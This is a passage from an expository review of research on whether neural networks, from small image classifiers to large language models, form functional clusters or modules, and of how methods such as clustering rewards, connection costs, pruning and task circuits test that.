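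The group tested specialization by switching off one cluster to see whether the network needed it, then switching off all the others to see whether that cluster was sufficient by itself. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. Another did well on ships and also helped with airplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front.

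### How the conclusion changed

The group first took results like these as evidence of specialization. In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024) reported that their clusters learned different, disjoint and smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10 labels. In a larger paper from February 2025, the group also said that clusters specialized by label. But it revised and retitled that paper in July 2025, and now writes that its clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits".

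The revised paper does not explain the change, but a comparison with networks trained without the reward for clustering probably prompted it. When the group ran the same tests on blocks of neurons in those networks, the blocks also specialized by label. Any quarter of a layer's neurons will probably matter more for some classes than for others, so specialization by label is not evidence that separating the clusters made them specialize.

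The group found no clear sign of extra specialization in language models either. They fine-tuned Gemma-1B, which has about a billion parameters, on chemistry questions. Its clusters hardly specialized by type of question, with or without the reward, and the clustered model performed worse.

The results for GPT-2 small are weak evidence either way, because the paper interprets one of them in two incompatible ways. When the group left on only one of the four clusters in a layer, the model failed on about 80 percent of samples whichever cluster was left on, a much larger share than in the ordinary model. This suggests that the clusters relied on each other. A second analysis considers how many clusters could handle each sample alone. According to the main text, only one or two could handle most samples, which would suggest some division of labor. According to an appendix, the graph counts the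 clusters that failed, so for many samples three of the four clusters were each sufficient, which would suggest redundancy.

The finding about smaller circuits has held up better. For each CIFAR-10 label, the group removed connections that did not contribute to the answer and measured how much of the network was left. On average, the circuits in the unclustered network had 61 percent more parameters than those in the clustered one. The group argues that the missing connections between clusters can't alone explain this difference, since they number only 1,024, or about 0.4 percent of the network's 271,424 parameters. The 1,024 figure appears to be a mistake, because dividing a 64-by-64 layer into four clusters leaves 1,024 connections inside the clusters and 3,072 between them. But even 3,072 is only about 1.1 percent of the parameters, so the argument still holds.

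The circuits may be smaller because the clusters are isolated, even if the clusters don't specialize in different subtasks. About 97 percent of the network's parameters are in the layer just before the clustered one. If one cluster is enough to recognize a label, the pruning procedure can discard everything in that layer that leads only to the other three clusters. The smaller circuit is easier to study, but the cluster may still handle many other labels.

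The method also separates clusters only within individual layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, every neuron that feeds the clustered layer can receive information from the whole image, and the output layer combines all the clusters, so each cluster can get the information it needs to work on every class. Béna and Goodman's modules, by contrast, specialized when they had separate inputs and almost no connections between them.

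### Charging for long connections

Another approach is to penalize long connections, as Clune and colleagues did in their evolution experiments, and let the clusters form by themselves. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, gave artificial neurons positions in space and added a similar cost to the training loss:

connection cost = sum of (length × |weight|) over all connections.

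A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 2 adds the same penalty as a weight of 1 over a distance of 1. If every connection had the same length, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Gradient descent can leave neurons far from the ones they need to connect to. The method therefore also swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer when this lowers the penalty, without changing what the network computes.

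Liu and colleagues call this brain-inspired modular training, since long connections are also costly in the brain. They measured the results with the modularity score Q:

| Task | Ordinary training | L1 penalty | Brain-inspired training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Modular addition | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
| Combining permutations | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
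| MNIST | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

The L1 penalty alone produces most of the increase in Q on the first two tasks, while the distance penalty matters more on the other two. Sparse graphs often have a high Q regardless of what they compute, and the study did not compare its networks with shuffled copies, so part of the increase may not reflect any useful structure. Performance usually fell only slightly. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.5 to 98.2 percent, although the error on one formula rose about tenfold from a very low level.

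Sometimes the clusters matched the parts of the task. In the first row of the table, the network had to compute y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄) and y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³, which share no inputs. It split into two parallel parts, one for each formula.

In modular addition, the clusters were just as visible but did not divide the task this way. The network had to add two numbers and wrap around at 59, and it formed three parallel modules. Removing one of them lowered accuracy from 100 percent to 15, 29 or 34 percent, depending on the module, so all three are very important by the lesion test. But they all contribute to the same answer. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, though the large drops suggest that each module only narrows down the answer, so the network needs all three. In a simple majority vote among three reliable voters, the other two could still give the right answer after one was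 lost.

These two examples used the same training method, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. A network can compute two unrelated formulas separately without any loss. Modular addition has only one answer, and the network learned to compute several partial versions of it in parallel. Liu and colleagues tested only small problems, and they warn that the wiring can vary considerably between random starts, although its overall structure remains similar.

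### Pruning down to the parts of a task

In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested more systematically whether a network's wiring can reveal the parts of a task. They began with Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, because the correct way to divide them into parts is easy to specify.

One function had four inputs and four outputs. The first two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and the last two outputs only on the last two inputs. To see whether a trained perceptron kept these halves apart, the researchers calculated the strength of the paths from each input to each output:

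path strength = sum, over all paths, of the product of the absolute weights along the path.

One can calculate this by multiplying the layers' matrices of absolute weights, without listing any paths.

Patil and colleagues trained nine perceptrons, with one, two or three hidden layers of 24, 36 or 48 neurons, and all nine learned the function perfectly. In the three with one hidden layer, paths between unrelated inputs and outputs were significantly weaker than paths between related ones. This was not true of the six deeper networks, which could still answer correctly because positive and negative signals along different paths can cancel out. Qian and colleagues found similar mixing and unmixing in their ordinarily trained perceptrons.

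The second function tested reuse. Its 16 outputs all depended on the same two intermediate values, which depended on three others. A network with hidden layers of only three and two neurons could learn it. Wider networks used nearly all their neurons to compute it, so their wiring didn't show that a few values were enough.

The researchers then pruned the networks as far as they could without losing accuracy. They removed the smallest weights, retrained the network and repeated this until accuracy fell, then went back a step and continued with smaller cuts. This separated the two halves of the first function. For the second function, pruning usually revealed the two reused neurons in the later layer but not the three in the earlier one.

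Removing whole neurons before individual connections solved this problem. In each round, the researchers estimated how much the network's error would change if each neuron's activity were set to zero, and removed the neurons with the least effect. Once each layer was as small as possible, they pruned the connections. The resulting networks had the expected structure for both functions.

To find the parts automatically, they grouped neurons in the same layer that had paths to the same neurons in later layers, then merged strongly connected groups across layers. This method recovered the structure of a wide range of Boolean functions and of two tasks based on MNIST digits.

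Patil and colleagues provide the best evidence here that clusters can match the parts of a task, because they knew in advance what those parts were. But their method leaves almost no spare neurons or connections, so the network has little room to mix unrelated computations. Filan and colleagues pruned 90 percent of the weights, which may still leave plenty of room on an easy task. The Boolean functions that Patil and colleagues used were also small enough to train on every possible input, which isn't possible with photographs or text.

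### Transformers with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformer language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the model was held at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Each circuit was sufficient for its task by this test, and it was also necessary, because removing it severely damaged performance.

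The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, then copies the type of the opening mark to the end, where the model has to close the quoted text.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes. It did, and such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction is stronger evidence about function than a drop in accuracy after a lesion, because the prediction depends on how the circuit works.

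However, these circuits are not clusters. Gao and colleagues found them by starting from a task, and might not have found them from the weights alone. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 such connections. Even in such a sparse model, most of a circuit's connections may lead outside it, so a clustering algorithm would be unlikely to group its neurons together. Some neurons also have other functions, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

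Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so they are unlikely to replace the most capable ones. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training translations between the activity of a sparse model and that of an ordinary one. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activity, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. This suggests that ordinary models contain similar features, although the group calls the results preliminary.

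*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights in these transformers can be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models. If so, sparsity can make a network easier to understand even when its neurons do not form separate clusters.

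## Do language models have functional clusters?

The first studies examined image classifiers, and only some of their methods carry over to transformers. Lesioning still works, but feature visualization is harder because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted in small steps. The weight graph is the hardest to adapt because it's unclear what its nodes and edges should be.

### What the nodes could be

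Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, which is a small perceptron with one hidden layer. Both use the residual stream, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each position in the text. Li and Subramani describe the stream as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds its result to. A component's input is therefore the sum of everything earlier components have added, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect a neuron in layer 20.

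One could make each number in the residual stream a node and connect it to the neurons that read or write it, but the resulting graph would depend on a largely arbitrary choice of coordinates. In most recent models, after a minor adjustment to the normalization steps, one can rotate the whole stream, and rotate the weights to match, without changing any output.

Suppose the stream has two numbers. Neurons a and b write to it, and neurons c and d in a later layer read from it. The table shows their weights before and after a 45-degree rotation.

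| Neurons | Original weights | Rotated weights |
|---|---|---|
| a (writes) and c (reads) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| b (writes) and d (reads) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The strength of the signal from a writer to a reader is the dot product of their weights. In both versions, it is 1 from a to c and from b to d, and 0 for the other two pairs. But the original graph falls into two disconnected pieces, with an n-cut of 0. In the rotated graph, all eight edges have the same absolute weight, and every division into two has an n-cut of at least 1. This problem is worse than the rescaling problem in ReLU networks because rescaling every neuron to a common standard doesn't fix it.

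A second option is to leave out the stream and use the signal strengths as edges between neurons. Rotation doesn't affect these edges, but there are a great many of them. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models that Li and Subramani studied, has 229,376 feed-forward neurons in 28 layers. About 25 billion pairs of these neurons are in different layers, which is roughly eight times the number of weights in the model.

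This graph would also leave out the attention heads. A head's weights determine what kind of information it can move, but how much it moves from one position to another depends on the text, so no fixed edge weight can fully represent the head.

The graph becomes manageable if each node is a whole attention head or feed-forward block. The models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 of these components. But a feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons, which may do unrelated things.

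The measurements of Pythia-70m treated each weight matrix separately, which avoided the choice but would miss any cluster that spans several layers.

### Groups based on weights

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*, made an early attempt to divide feed-forward blocks into functional parts, grouping neurons either by their weights or by their activations. They started from the observation that few neurons are active at once. In a 700-million-parameter version of the language model T5, 90 percent of inputs activated fewer than 5 percent of the neurons. If neurons that are active together were in the same group, the model could skip most groups for each input. Engineers call a network that works this way a mixture of experts, and each group an expert.

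Zhang and colleagues formed the weight-based groups by treating each neuron's incoming weights as the coordinates of a point and applying a version of k-means that makes all groups the same size, here 32 neurons. For the activation-based groups, they built a graph of the neurons in a block, weighting the edge between two neurons by the product of their activities, summed over the inputs that activated both. They then cut this graph into groups with strong internal connections. For both kinds of group, they trained a small additional network to predict which groups each input would need.

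The models kept more than 95 percent of their original performance while using 10 to 30 percent of their feed-forward parameters for each input. This is better than sparse activity alone would explain, because if a random 5 percent of neurons were active, about 81 percent of groups of 32 neurons would contain at least one active neuron. Neurons in the same group probably work together, although a model might also tolerate losing weakly active neurons.

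However, the main T5 experiments used the activation-based groups, which worked best, so they are not evidence about the weights. Even the weight-based method differs from clustering the weight graph, because it groups neurons that have similar incoming weights rather than strong connections to each other, and it ignores their outgoing weights. It also considers signs, so two neurons with exactly opposite incoming weights end up far apart. Neurons with nearly identical incoming weights are near-copies, so the redundancy objection to the image results applies at least as strongly here.

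Newer models complicate this method too. In many of them, each feed-forward neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and one set, the gate, controls how much of the other's signal gets through. *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) clusters the gate weights and applies the same division to the other weights. That is reasonable for predicting which neurons will be active, but a weight graph would have to represent both sets.

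In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) asked whether groups of neurons with similar weights match the neurons that matter for particular subjects. They used k-means to form the groups, with 96 per layer in a vision transformer and 128 per layer in the language model Mistral 7B. Separately, they selected neurons for each kind of image or text by comparing each neuron's average activation on that kind with its average on a general collection.

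For each kind of text, researchers removed enough of the neurons selected for it to lower Mistral's accuracy on that text by about 20 percent. Removing the neurons for articles from PubMed Central, a medical archive, reduced accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65 percent of its original level but left professional law at 98 percent. The effects were not always this specific. Removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 percent, whereas removing the neurons for the proceedings reduced it only to 78 percent.

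The weight-based groups matched the subject neurons better in early and late layers than in the middle ones. This is the most direct evidence here of a link between weights and function in a transformer, but the control is weak. Pochinkov and colleagues compared each trained model with a single untrained one. The neurons selected for different subjects overlapped in similar patterns in both, so some of the apparent organization comes from the texts and images or the network's design rather than from training. Unlike a shuffled copy, an untrained model also has a different distribution of weights from the trained model. None of the language-model studies discussed here clusters a transformer's weight graph and compares it with shuffled copies, so they don't show whether language models have any relative clusterability.

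### Communities based on pruning

*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) based its groups on pruning. It studied three related models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. Its "modules" are whole weight matrices. Each layer has seven, four in the attention heads and three in the feed-forward block.

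The group pruned each model once for each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded what share of each matrix remained. It also had ChatGPT label up to 100 questions from each set with the cognitive skills they require, chosen from a list of 53. It combined the two to give each matrix a skill profile, strongly linked matrices with similar profiles, and divided the resulting network into clusters with a standard community-detection algorithm.

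Two matrices are linked in this network if they matter for the same skills, whether or not signals pass between them. The paper found that the communities had significantly different mixtures of skills, but this is less surprising given that the method grouped matrices by their skills.

Categories from psychology, such as memory, language and social cognition, are a fairer comparison. Bhandari and colleagues grouped the skills by the matrices they rely on, then used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the groups matched these categories. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance. It stayed between roughly −0.05 and 0.08 for every model and pruning level they tested.

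They then tested whether the communities were useful for fine-tuning. For each community, they chose question sets that matched its skills and fine-tuned the model on them, changing either only that community, only a random set of matrices of the same size, or all the matrices. Fine-tuning all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Fine-tuning the matching community changed the weights more than fine-tuning the random set did, but it did not give significantly higher accuracy.

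That result counts against strong specialization at the level of whole matrices, but two details make it less decisive. First, the random sets were not very random, since they included the same types of attention matrix as the community, taken from one or two layers away, and neighboring layers may do similar work. Second, the group validated on only 100 questions. At that size, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage.

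Fine-tuning is also an indirect test of what a part of the network already does, because a random set of matrices might learn a skill it didn't support before, just as a person can learn to write with the other hand.

### Modules based on activations

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons by their activations in three versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They sorted the neurons and a collection of texts into modules at the same time, so each module consists of a set of neurons and a set of texts that activate them strongly.

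The method looks for the division that maximizes the product of two numbers. One is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own module, after putting all neurons on the same scale. The other rewards modules of similar size. If n_k is the number of neurons in module k multiplied by its number of texts, then for K modules

balance = K/(1/n_1 + … + 1/n_K).

Two modules with 50 neurons and 50 texts each have a balance of 2,500. If one module has 99 of each and the other has 1 of each, the balance is only about 2. This prevents the tiny groups that can make an n-cut misleading. The algorithm starts from a rough division and moves one neuron or text at a time, choosing the move that increases the product most, until no move increases it.

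In the 7-billion-parameter model with ten modules, the product was 25.2 (in the paper's units), compared with 16.9 for the best of five other clustering methods. A higher value is expected, since the new method maximizes this product and the others don't. Language models labeled each module by summarizing the texts that activated it, using labels such as programming, mathematics and writing. When Yu and colleagues increased the number of modules in the 3-billion-parameter model from 10 to 20, a programming module split into modules for debugging and for software systems.

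To check the modules against known categories, the researchers averaged the activity within each of the ten modules and trained a simple classifier to identify the type of text from these averages. It was right 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the best alternative. With 15 modules, the figures were 82 and 79 percent. The researchers did not test random groups of neurons, whose average activity might also reveal a good deal about the text.

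The modules are "decoupled" partly by assumption, because the method puts every neuron in exactly one module. The group's main experiments include no lesions, so they show what activates the neurons, but not whether removing the mathematics module would impair mathematics and leave translation intact.

### Tasks that share a brain network

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups based on task circuits. The researchers chose 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They ran the tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

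Every task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" calls for "are", and "The key on the table" calls for "is". The researchers scored each feed-forward neuron as

score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient,

where the gradient is how much a small change in the neuron's activity shifts the model toward the original answer. A neuron that distinguishes "key" from "keys" scores near zero if it has no influence on the verb. Adding up the scores over all pairs and keeping the top 0.1 percent of neurons gave between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model.

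The overlap between two tasks is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either list. It averaged 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. Two tasks in the same domain therefore shared roughly 23 percent of their neurons, and two from different domains about 6 percent. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

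Even tasks in different domains are far from completely separate. They share about 60 times as many neurons as expected by chance, since two random lists of this size would overlap by about 0.05 percent.

To lesion the neurons on one task's list, Han and colleagues gave them the activity they would have on a different task's alternative prompt. The table shows the average drop in that second task's accuracy, in percentage points, by the domain of the lesioned neurons.

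| Domain of the neurons | Tasks | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The paper's main figures are 25.9 points within domains and 2.5 points between them. Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. If every domain counted equally, the within-domain figure would be about 19 points. For social reasoning, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for the comparison in the table).

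The size of the drops also depends on the kind of lesion, because activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model toward a wrong answer instead of just removing information. The group repeated the test on Qwen2.5-32B with each neuron held at its average activity. The drops within domains shrank to 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language, 1.8 for physical reasoning and 1.9 for social reasoning, compared with 0.6 between domains for all four. The drops were still larger within domains than between them, but the lesions in physical and social reasoning did little damage to performance in any domain.

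Similar wording could explain some of the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts instead of their neurons, and the best of four measures reached an adjusted Rand index of only 0.39. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. GPT-2 small can do the language tasks but almost none of the others. In that model, the language tasks separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate clearly from each other. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain all of the overlap, though none of these checks isolates the effect of a shared template.

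The study shows that language models separate these four kinds of task, but its comparison with the brain is less secure. Many of the 46 tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner, and the researchers assigned them to brain networks based on what those networks generally do, so some tasks may not activate the expected part of a human brain.

Han and colleagues also suggest that specialization develops because separate neurons keep different computations, and the learning of different skills, from interfering with each other. In a brain, active neurons use energy, which might favor giving each task its own small set of neurons, but language model training doesn't penalize activity. This rules out a penalty on activity as the explanation, but not the penalty on connections that Clune and colleagues studied, since training often penalizes large weights.

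### Circuits for linguistic form

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, got a less clear-cut result. They also derived their groups from task circuits, but they defined a circuit as a set of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box contains an apple.

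For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85 percent of the model's performance. To measure this, they gave all the other connections the signals from an altered prompt and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit − altered)/(intact − altered),

where each term is a performance score and "altered" is the score when every connection carries the altered signal. If the intact model scores 0.9 and the fully altered one 0.1, a circuit that scores 0.78 has a faithfulness of 0.85.

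The median overlap between the circuits for the first five tasks was 0.15, barely above the 0.11 between circuits for tasks of different kinds. The overlap should be strong if language models had a single network for linguistic form. However, differences in circuit size lower these numbers. For example, the circuit for verb agreement contains 0.71 percent of the model's connections and the one for answering questions about colored objects contains 3.00 percent, so their overlap could not exceed 0.24 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one.

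Hanna and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit for one task could do another. Circuits for linguistic form did better on other tasks of form than on tasks of the other kind, and circuits for the other kind did better on tasks of their own kind. Circuits for the same kind of task may do similar work through different connections, in which case counting shared connections would understate what they have in common.

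### Do the results conflict?

The two studies in sharpest apparent conflict agree about single neurons. Han and colleagues found separate neurons for separate domains. Li and Subramani found little difference between removing a task's own circuit and removing another task's, but only for circuits made of attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, not for circuits made of single neurons.

Both results can be true of the same model. Suppose a feed-forward block has 8,000 neurons, of which 50 matter only for addition and another 50 only for grammar. Removing either set damages one skill, but removing the whole block damages both. Li and Subramani found that many of the components circuits share are feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, these blocks were 14 of the 17 components that belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. The fine-tuning experiment by Bhandari and colleagues is also too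 coarse to distinguish sets of neurons within a block, because each feed-forward matrix serves thousands of neurons.

Components can sometimes be specific to one task too. Removing those that belonged to the addition circuit but not to another task's circuit eliminated 95 percent of the model's accuracy on addition and only 25 percent on the other tasks. Addition was the only one of the six tasks for which removing components had such a specific effect.

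Another weakness of neuron circuits is that they vary from one example to the next. Li and Subramani found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and counted a unit as part of the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of them. When the units were heads and blocks, the task's circuit made up 89 percent of a typical example's circuit with one method of finding circuits and 78 percent with another. When the units were neurons, it made up only about 4 percent with either method.

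This result is fairly consistent with that of Han and colleagues, although they added up scores over all the examples and did not report whether the same neurons mattered each time. Each example's circuit contained 10 percent of the model's neurons, so the 4 percent of the circuit that recurred amounts to about 0.4 percent of all neurons. Han and colleagues kept only the top 0.1 percent. Both studies may have found a small group of neurons that the model uses repeatedly for a task, along with many others that vary with the example.

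The specialization also weakens as the groups grow. In Qwen2.5-32B, with domains weighted equally, lesioning the top 0.05 percent of neurons did about 13 times as much damage within a domain as outside it, but lesioning the top 5 percent did only 2.6 times as much. A method that assigns every neuron to a module, like that of Yu and colleagues, therefore has to include many neurons that are not very specialized.

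The results on linguistic form are harder to reconcile. Han and colleagues found that language was the most separate of their four domains, while Hanna and colleagues found little extra overlap among tasks involving linguistic form. Two of the eight language tasks in Han and colleagues' study came from Hanna and colleagues. Han and colleagues used much larger models and compared neurons instead of connections between components. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and running both methods on the same models would show which one does.

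The circuit found for a task depends heavily on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani used two methods, and the circuits of heads and blocks they found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23. With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A single published circuit is therefore weak evidence about which parts of a model a task needs, although the contrast between neurons and larger components appeared with both methods.

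None of this shows that the specialized neurons form clusters in the weights. Han and colleagues found that neurons for the four domains are mostly mixed together in the same middle and late layers. Neurons in the same layer have no direct connections. Arithmetic neurons in different layers might still have unusually strong connections to each other, or they might be connected no more strongly to each other than to grammar neurons. To find out, one could compare the signal strengths between the listed neurons with those between random neurons from the same layers.
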